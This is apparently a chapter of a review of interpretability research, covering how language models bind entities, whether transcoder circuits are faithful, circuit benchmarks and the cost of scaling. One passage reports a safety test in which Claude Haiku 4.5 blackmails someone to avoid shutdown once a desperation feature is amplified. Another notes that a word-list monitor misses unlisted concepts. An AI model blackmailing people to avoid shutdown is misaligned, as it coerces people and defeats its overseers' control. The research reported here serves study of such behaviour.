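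Long texts weaken these mechanisms in different ways. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the entries, the word mechanism lost influence as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, order carried almost no information about entries in the first half of the list, except the first. They suggest these two effects together may explain why language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs.

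### Two kinds of match in one attention score

Those results come from the model's answers. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for order and word identity inside the attention heads that do the searching. A head's score for a position is the product of a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. Kamath and colleagues split such scores with features from a trained sparse autoencoder. Lee and colleagues' method needs no trained features, only two averages:

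$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{same order}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{different order}].$$

Suppose that queries and keys consist of two unrelated numbers, one for order and one for the word, and that each is 1 or −1. When the orders match, the product of the two order numbers is always 1, and when they differ it is always −1. All other products have the same average in both cases and cancel. The result is

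$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which picks out the number for order. In a real head, a standard matrix decomposition finds the directions in the same way.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts with nine objects in nine boxes and examined heads that attend to the correct box. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten. They then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect. A single head can thus combine matching by order with matching by word identity.

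Some of the attention score remains unexplained. Researchers can't identify the remainder with this method because they have to decide which property to look for before they compute the averages.

### Tracing an address

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, show most directly what a model holds before it retrieves a value. In their account, the model stores an address at the same token as the value. Later, it forms a matching pointer at the last token of the question, and attention uses the match to fetch the value.

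In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers then copied the last token's state from the second story into the first. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", while copying it from layer 56 of 80 onward changed the answer to "tea".

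Neither run would have produced the answer "beer" by itself. The copied state must have represented something like "the first drink mentioned", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. The carry experiment in the previous section lacked this safeguard, because its predicted answer was also the answer to the problem that supplied the patch.

In factual recall, the middle step between Dallas and Austin is Texas, which has a name that a lens can put at the top of its list. In Carla's story, the middle step is an address, and for nearly 20 layers the last token apparently holds that address and no drink. A lens might show nothing useful in those layers, or perhaps a word like "first". The J-lens could have particular trouble because it averages over prompts, and an address raises "beer" in one story and "tea" in another, so much of the address's effect may cancel out. Prakash and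 colleagues used patching and did not try a lens, so this is a prediction. If it holds, an empty readout in the middle layers would be normal for tasks that depend on binding.

### Following a value through a program

A model can also move the value itself from place to place. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as "b=8" or "q=b", and a final line that names a variable. The model has to find that variable's value by tracing back through one to four assignments. The other assignments are distractors, including chains that branch off from the right one. Many of these chains are long, so picking the number at the end of the longest chain doesn't work.

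The model learned the task in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the number on line 1 or 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The middle-phase shortcut works fairly well because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. In that phase, the model got over 90 percent of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65 percent when it was on line 2.

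Wu and colleagues traced values through the finished model by running a second version of each program with a different digit at the start of the chain. They copied hidden states from this run into the original run, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the model output the new digit. In a program that contains "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q" and asks for z, the value moves from the 8 to the b in "q=b", and then to the q in "z=q". It then reaches the z in the last line and finally the colon after it, where the model answers.

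Successive moves happen deeper in the network. For programs that the shortcut can't solve, attention heads in layers 6 and 7 carry out the first move, and heads in layers 7 to 9 mainly carry out the next two. Heads in layer 11 bring the digit to the output position. One head in layer 8 helps with both the second and third moves, which suggests that the value has a similar format at each position. The model seems to follow one assignment at a time, although a transformer could in principle follow long chains in fewer layers by doubling the number of assignments it covers with each layer.

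Wu and colleagues also found that the state at the right-hand side of an assignment encodes both the number and the variable it is assigned to. Ten directions encode the number, and 26 others encode the variable. Swapping the number directions had the intended effect in 92 percent of cases, and swapping the variable directions did in 87 percent.

The trace is incomplete for the longest chains. In programs with four assignments to follow, changing a single state beyond the second assignment no longer affected the answer, even though the model solves these programs. Perhaps several positions carry the value by then, so changing one isn't enough.

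The model also kept the shortcut throughout training. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two steps, the finished model sends the digit straight to the final colon in layer 1. It follows the chain only when the shortcut would be wrong. A trace of one program can therefore mislead readers about how the same model handles another.

### Objects that change places

So far the pairings have stayed fixed. When objects move, a model could update its record of where they are after every sentence, or work out the changes only when a question comes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, tested which of these happens. Their texts describe a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes R and S. The model must then say what Box R contains.

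In Gemma-2 9B, information about the sock went directly from the first mention of "sock" to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg then copied the state at the end of the swap sentence from a run with a different arrangement. If the model had made a new list of contents by that point, this should have changed its answers about all three boxes, but it affected only the box in question. Copying the state at the final colon had a stronger effect and worked for every box. They conclude that the model keeps the original tags and redirects the search, so that a question about Box R, which has tag 0, becomes a search for the object with tag 1.

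Path patching narrowed the mechanism to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages, the model still picked the right object in 89 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of heads of the same size. In the heads that direct the search, shifting the tag in the query moved the strongest attention to the other pair in 47 percent of cases, and shifting the tags in the keys did so in 31 percent. Shifting both, which should make them match again, reduced this to 12 percent. In two Llama models, the keys mattered far more than the query and the two shifts did not cancel out, so the evidence for tag matching is weaker there.

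Oh and Demberg caution that each of their texts contains only one relevant swap, and that the circuit may leave out backup components. Several swaps in a row would be a harder test, because the model would have to apply them in order.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences in which objects enter, leave and move between seven boxes. They trained linear probes on the last token of the question in CodeLlama 13B. For objects in the text, probes for the contents of the queried box were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes for which box an object was in, regardless of the question, stayed below 30 percent, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The probes also did not find earlier contents of the queried box in earlier layers. The model seems to gather all the relevant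 sentences at once when the question arrives, instead of replaying the changes in order. A linear probe could miss a record in some other format, but the model's mistakes support the same conclusion.

Those mistakes come from how the model handles removal. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes can read a "removed" mark both at "jar" and at the box number, and they read it somewhat better at the box number. Yet erasing it there did not change the answer, while erasing it at "jar" brought the jar back. The mark that the model uses therefore belongs to the object and not to the pairing of object and box. That caused no errors in the original test, where no two boxes held the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors elsewhere, and wrote new tests to check:

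| New test | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama 13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at the best layer corrected 59 to 74 percent of the errors in the first two tests. It helped less with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right. Predicting unknown errors supports a mechanism more strongly than explaining answers already seen. However, the 1 percent figure shows that the larger model can avoid the problem in at least one case.

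### What makes such mechanisms emerge

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) argue that binding depends more on the variety of the training data than on the transformer design, even though attention looks well suited to matching tags. They trained small networks from scratch on two tasks.

In their binding task, the input is a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the answer is "tall". To test for tags, they averaged the hidden state at the last word over many questions about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and swapped the two averages. They estimated the averages from half of the names and tested them on the other half, so the edit couldn't rely on particular names. In a transformer trained on varied data, the answer switched to the other pair's value every time.

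The rate fell to 23 percent when the vocabulary had only five words, and to 44 percent when each word appeared only as a name or only as a value during training. The other task is to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new words. On this task, a similar edit almost never worked after training on 200 examples and always worked after 100,000. Some networks trained on small vocabularies first solved the task without an abstract representation and developed one only after much more training.

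An MLP without attention also reached 100 percent on both tasks. Li and Webb conclude that attention isn't necessary for such mechanisms, though transformers learned the pattern task in about half as many steps.

The binding result is narrower than the one from LLaMA. Li and Webb's edit changes only which pair the network looks up, and doesn't test whether names and values carry matching tags. In a five-word input, the answer is always the second or the fourth word, so a rule like "use the fourth word" would pass the test as well as a tag would. How the MLP network carries out the lookup is still unknown.

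## Checking the traces against known answers

Tracing through a substitute model is risky because the substitute may reach the right output by a method the original doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to two programs that both sort every list correctly but move the items differently. A trace would then show intermediate quantities that the original never computes, or leave out ones that it does. Nobody knows the true method inside a large model, so researchers test their tools on small networks whose workings they know, and check individual predictions in the original model.

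### What the scores measure

The most common score for a circuit compares outputs. Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to an altered prompt. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

For $m(C)$, every component outside the circuit takes its value from the altered prompt, and for $m(\varnothing)$ all components do. The score is the recovered share from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit. It only tests whether the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the network does, so it doesn't show what the circuit's components compute.

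A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, but this only finds gaps for the sets of heads tested. Making a circuit minimal can make it less complete, because a backup head looks superfluous until the main head fails.

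One score for attribution graphs, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features rather than starting at an error node. The 61 percent that Ameisen and colleagues found for a CLT is a replacement score. Their completeness score gives partial credit to nodes that get some of their input from errors. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output exactly would get perfect scores on both, even if it used the wrong method.

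Tests of agreement under perturbation compare the graph with the original model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran such a test on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text. In each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time from the original model, and measured how the input to each of the others changed. They then compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking the graph predicts. The average correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain an image feature and 0.55 for those that explain a text feature. Ameisen and colleagues reported 0.72 for a similar test on a language model. Two pairs of features with about the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in their actual effect. The test also can't detect a step that the substitute has no feature for.

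### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example is a network that computes absolute values. For each input $x_i$ it outputs

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each $x_i$. Olah then repeated one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, so that it made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and writes out the whole answer at once:

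$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The features for the first three inputs shifted so that they no longer respond to $p$. The original network does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder has memorised a case that the network computes like any other.

The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the memorised answer needs only one active feature for $p$, while the true method needs three. Olah found that memorising features appear when the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty is large enough.

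Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $p$, the memorising feature has strength $3 - 2 = 1$, and the output is correct. If the third input falls to 0.5, the first three outputs should be 1, 1 and 0.5, but the memorising feature alone has strength 0.5 and gives 0.5 for all three. Each of these outputs depends on all three inputs in the substitute, but on only one in the original.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, penalises this difference directly. It adds a term to the training loss,

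$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

where each $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Computing both matrices in full would cost too much, so the method compares their effects on random vectors. In the toy network this removed the memorising feature, though the features for the first three inputs remained slightly off.

A transcoder could still match the Jacobian misleadingly by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which change the derivatives while adding almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real model. If a feature shares its neurons with others, the true Jacobian also contains small traces of those other features, which a clean description should leave out. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

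A transcoder has to match the true MLP output at every layer, which also limits how much it can differ from the model's own computation. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match the output at every layer, but it can use features from much earlier layers to do so.

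### Two steps that look like one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to see whether a CLT would exploit this freedom. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

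The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which uses only the intermediate values $e$ to $h$. For inputs 1, −1, −1, 1, both $e$ and $h$ are 1, so $i$ is 1 and the answer is true. If $c$ changes to 1, $h$ drops to 0, and so does $i$.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected a false XOR. These features wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. A trace through this CLT goes straight from the inputs to the answer, and $e$ to $h$ are by-products that don't affect it. But in the real network, blocking the signal between the two layers destroys the answer. Transcoders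 trained separately for each layer did learn a second-layer feature that reads $e$ to $h$.

The usual CLT penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. Before the tanh flattens the penalty, one feature writing to 25 layers therefore counts as 5, while 25 separate features, each writing to one layer, count as 25. The penalty is lower when an early feature writes the later results than when new features activate where the model computes them.

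This is a serious problem for tracing intermediate quantities, because the CLT gets the output right but omits the step that a researcher wants to find. The model may have used a bridge entity even if the CLT graph for a two-hop question shows none. For the same reason, the direct edge from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be a real shortcut or part of the two-step route that the CLT has compressed. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because swapping Texas for California changed Haiku's own answer to Sacramento.

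CLTs trained on real language models show signs of the same bias. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders they built up steadily with depth. Crosscoders, another kind of sparse dictionary trained across layers, can also give a false impression of depth. According to *fmxcoders*, crosscoder features appear to spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average drive each feature.

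In one case, the two kinds of transcoder gave different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma-2 2B completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph combines general features for present-tense verbs with features for words like "sell" and "sale". Weakening the verb features changed the output to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph has no equivalent verb features, which makes the prediction look like pure recall of a memorised text.

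Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which account is right, because nobody knows the true circuit. The steering result favours the per-layer account, since the verb features also matter outside the licence, but the per-layer transcoders could be introducing structure that the model lacks. The toy network also makes memorising unusually easy, because it has only 16 inputs. A lookup table for a realistic range of text might need far too many features.

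One commenter argued that a mismatch like this matters only if the circuit makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange replied that two methods of multiplying can agree on every input and still use different intermediate steps. The commenter's standard is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict behaviour, but a claim that the model computed a particular intermediate value also requires the circuit's steps to match the model's.

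The simplest proposed fix is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to $N$ layers counts as $N$. Lange and colleagues had not tried this, but another commenter did while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active features were distributed across layers. A second option is to let features write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would cut the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its window. The most direct check on a particular graph is to block the signal between two layers in the original model. If this breaks the behaviour even though the graph shows only one step, the graph is probably missing a step.

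### MIB, a benchmark for circuits and variables

Mueller and colleagues designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same tasks. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating variables. Both include the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variable track also covers facts about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small network trained to contain a known circuit.

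Because a larger circuit can reproduce the output more easily, the circuit track measures faithfulness at several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections up to all of them. If $C_k$ is a circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two summary scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A circuit's CPR is higher when it favours the right answer more strongly, even if it does so more than the full model. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. On the Mary-and-John sentences in Gemma, one method scored a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits may be useful for finding what helps performance, but they are a poor description of what the model does.

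For the known circuit, the benchmark reports the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Some of the results were:

| How the method scores connections | GPT-2, names (CMD) | Qwen, names (CMD) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
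| Attribution patching, averaged over several inputs between the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over several activations between the two runs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Averaging over inputs did best overall on CPR and CMD. Patching connections one at a time measures each one's effect exactly, but it did badly on Qwen and worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection doesn't always predict the effect of removing many together.

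Only the last column checks a circuit against a known answer, and the methods rank differently there. The method with the best overall scores on outputs came slightly behind ordinary attribution patching. One artificial network with one task can't settle which method is best, but the result shows that a method can be better at matching the output without being better at finding the right connections.

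In the variable track, the score is interchange intervention accuracy. Methods differ in which part of the hidden state they swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace, while other methods select from ready-made units, such as individual numbers in the hidden state or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a later competition that used the benchmark. One team added a small non-linear network to DAS during training. These are the results for two variables in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

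| What the method swaps | A city's country | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 47% | 46% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 50% | 58% |
| Selected individual numbers | 53% | 66% |
| A DAS subspace | 58% | 77% |
| A DAS subspace, with non-linear training | 70% | 81% |

Sparse autoencoder features never beat the individual numbers in these averages, for any task or model in the benchmark. At the best layer, they were ahead by one point in a few cases. They did better than principal components, another standard way of choosing directions, at finding the answer to multiple-choice questions, where there were only about 100 training examples. The autoencoders were general-purpose ones published by other groups, so their training used no information about the variables, while DAS trains on the hypothesised algorithm. The comparison therefore shows that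 these features are poor units for locating a variable that researchers have already specified, but it does not test how useful they are for discovering unexpected ones.

Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can find a variable that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues showed with random networks. A version without the extra network reached the same 70 percent for countries, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on that network's capacity. But that version did no better than ordinary DAS on the carry in addition, which MIB's original methods had also failed to locate convincingly.

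The competition brought smaller gains in finding circuits, and no entry was best on every test. One team averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR on the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on the multiple-choice questions with Llama it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 of the benchmark's best general method.

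### Errors that build up with depth

Transcoders train on the true input to each layer. If they replace several layers at once, each one receives the output of the imperfect replacements before it. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured the effect in CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model that classifies images. The image enters as patches, and an extra summary token collects the information for the final classification. On a set of images with 100 classes, the CLT explained 91 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. Classification accuracy was:

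| MLPs replaced | At the summary token only | At all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 61.65% |
| Last 2 | 61.39% | 61.20% |
| Last 5 | 61.86% | 62.08% |
| Last 9 | 61.69% | 54.84% |
| All 12 | 61.74% | 51.12% |

Errors in the patches cause most of the loss in accuracy, especially when they begin in early layers. Replacing the MLPs only at the summary token preserves accuracy, probably in part because the patches, which carry the image, still pass through the original MLPs. When the MLPs were replaced everywhere, the CLT had no advantage over per-layer transcoders, which kept an accuracy of 53.89 percent. Chatzoudis and colleagues found the same pattern on two other image sets.

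A modified model can also have high accuracy without reproducing the original's outputs. With the last five MLPs replaced, the model was slightly more accurate than the original, so it must have classified some images differently.

Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 MLPs in 16 of the image generator's 57 blocks. The generator runs its blocks four times to produce an image. Over 512 prompts, the final internal representation of the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original, where 1 would be identical. The composition and style mostly stayed the same, but textures and small objects changed. The experiment didn't vary the number of replaced layers, so it's weaker evidence about depth than the CLIP results.

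In attribution graphs, error nodes correct for this drift. The corrected image generator had a similarity of at least 0.985 to the original, but the corrections guarantee this closeness for the prompt in question. In graphs for image features, features accounted for 46 percent of the total to be explained and error nodes for 30 percent. Part of the error nodes' share came from features that the search reached its limit before tracing. In graphs for text features, features accounted for 84 percent and error nodes for 3.5 percent.

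The replacement score falls as paths get longer, because errors enter at every step. If a tenth of the input to every node comes from errors, the prompt accounts for 81 percent of a result after two steps but only 35 percent after ten. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) score better largely because their paths are shorter. If a path is shorter because it skips a step the model actually performs, the score rises even though the description is less accurate.

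### Similar features with different effects

Even when a feature is real, its label may not reveal what it does. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, May 2026) describes two CLT features that were active when a Claude model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted green-related words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

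The features that each one connects to explained the difference. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for the colour codes used in web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore predicted that the second would matter for a question about the code for green. When they inhibited it on that question, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

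The next test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 meant it always put the right one first, and 0.5 was equivalent to guessing. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when it also saw the output words each feature favours and its strongest downstream connections. In these deliberately difficult cases, the labels that researchers usually rely on were thus barely better than guessing, and the added information helped only modestly.

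The same approach helped with a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Among several features related to desperation, only one connected to features about acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model resort to blackmail.

Mazur and colleagues compared attribution graphs with a simpler way of choosing which features to suppress. Their image generator tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one, so they suppressed a feature for red together with three others. When they chose the three from an attribution graph, the requested colour appeared in 82.1 percent of images. When they chose features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one, it appeared in 76.7 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features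 chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8 percent of images, compared with 21.7 percent for the other method.

### More than one valid circuit

The discussion so far has assumed that there is one right description to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests this assumption on small networks that compute Boolean functions, where it's possible to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network didn't identify a single description either, because more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place.

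A network could compute XOR twice, in separate halves, and answer "true" if either half does. One half checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then combines the results. The other checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Each half alone always gives the right answer. A researcher who finds only the first half will report "both inputs are on" as an intermediate quantity, while one who finds only the second will report quantities such as "the first but not the second". Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but each is incomplete because it omits the other half.

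In this example, both descriptions are true of part of the network, and disabling each half in turn would reveal the redundancy. Cases are harder when two interpretations of the same components pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Additional criteria can rule out some rival interpretations, particularly if they include swaps for which the rivals predict different answers, as in the small network that computed $(a+b) \times c$. If no feasible experiment separates two interpretations, they make the same testable predictions, but researchers still can't tell which intermediate quantity the model computed.

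## Larger models, longer inputs and reasoning spread over many tokens

Most traces so far explain one output token after a short prompt, often in a model with a few billion parameters. An AI agent may read thousands of tokens and write thousands more, using a model that may be hundreds of times larger. A trace can therefore grow with the number and width of the model's layers, the length of the input, and the number of output tokens to explain.

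### How fast a trace grows

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active features at a typical token, so a ten-token prompt gives a graph of about 2,350 nodes before pruning. An edge can run from any feature to any feature in a later layer, at the same position or a later one, so the graph has about 1.5 million possible edges. A prompt 100 times longer, with 1,000 tokens, has 235,000 nodes and about 14 billion possible edges, nearly 10,000 times as many. If each layer keeps the same number of active features, doubling the number of layers doubles the nodes and roughly quadruples the possible edges.

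Generating more text increases the number of graphs as well as the number of nodes. Each graph explains one output token, so a 500-token answer needs 500 graphs. They share most of their nodes, because the features at earlier positions don't change as the model generates more tokens. After a 100-token prompt, all 500 graphs draw on the same 140,000 or so features. But each graph has its own ranking of those features, so a person has to read each one, which takes 500 to 1,000 hours in total at one to two hours per graph.

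Patching has the same problem. Testing every hidden state takes 160 runs for a 16-layer model on a ten-token prompt, but 800,000 runs for an 80-layer model on a 10,000-token prompt, and each of those runs processes a much longer text.

### What the tools cost

In March 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues released open-source software for training CLTs, described in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and about 1 billion parameters. Training on 307 million tokens of text took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. Compression cut the storage needed for the model's activity on that text from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

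Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for this model and GPT-2, so roughly a fifth of the influence on the output still starts at error nodes, even in models this small. They also tried training directly for a higher score, but the results were unstable.

Seventeen hours is affordable, but the cost rises steeply with the size of the model. By their formula, a CLT has about

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\, e\, d^2$$

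parameters for $L$ layers, a stream of width $d$ and $e$ features per dimension. Per-layer transcoders need $2Led^2$, and a Jacobian lens, with one matrix per layer, needs $Ld^2$. With $e = 32$, as in the Llama CLT, the sizes are:

| | 16 layers, width 2,048 | 80 layers, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 67 million | 5.4 billion |
| Per-layer transcoders | 4.3 billion | 340 billion |
| CLT | 18 billion | 7 trillion |

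The right-hand column has the dimensions of a typical 70-billion-parameter model, so its CLT would be about 100 times larger than the model itself.

Large companies can pay for some of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools have over 1 trillion parameters in total, and making them required storing about 110 petabytes of data. DeepMind called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Neuronpedia hosts a transcoder with about 262,000 features for a single layer of the 27B model. The largest model that *Gemma Scope 2* covers is still much smaller than Kimi K2, an open model with 1 trillion parameters.

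Using active features more efficiently is one way to make graphs less work to read. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) lets a CLT divide its active features unevenly between layers instead of giving every layer the same quota.

The J-lens takes far less compute. *Anthropic's J-Lens* timed the fitting on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. On one modest data-centre chip, it took about 6.7 hours with 1,000 prompts and 40 minutes with 100. The maker of *jspace-lenses* used 40 prompts to fit a lens for a 1.3-billion-parameter model overnight on a laptop. A public lens for the far larger *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* was fitted on only 25 prompts.

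Reading the lens at every token can still be expensive. On GPT-2 medium, ranking the whole vocabulary at one layer adds 17 percent to the model's own computation, and doing so at all 24 layers costs about four times as much as running the model. A monitor that checks only $C$ chosen words at $K$ layers is much cheaper, because it needs one dot product per word. It adds a share of about

$$\frac{KC}{12Ld},$$

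which is under 2 percent for 1,000 words at five layers. In the 80-layer model from the table, the same monitor would add less than 0.1 percent. It would miss any concept that nobody put on the list, though, and a lens doesn't show which components computed a value.

### Automated graph reading

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces much of the manual labelling with fixed rules. Graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma-2 2B contain 600 to 5,000 features. For the Dallas prompt, an initial filter by influence leaves 1,182 features.

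A language model then writes a handful of related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and the program records where each feature is most active in them. If a feature consistently peaks on one content word, the program labels it a detector for that word. If a feature outside the early layers peaks on words like "is" or "the" near a content word, the program labels it "say" plus that word. Other rules identify features for broader concepts and for relations. The extra prompts matter because one prompt can be misleading. For example, one feature in layer 20 looked like a detector for "is" on the original prompt, but on the others it peaked on "is", "the" and "as" just before "capital", so the program labeled it "say capital".

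Merging features with the same label put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "say Austin". The reduced graph's replacement score, which counts only influence that passes through grouped features, was 0.53. A hand-labelled version used 21 features and scored 0.30.

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by swapping labelled groups of features in the model. For example, when they suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota, the answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. As a control, they repeated each swap with the same number of random features in each layer, chosen from outside the labelled groups.

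| Subject of the prompts | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

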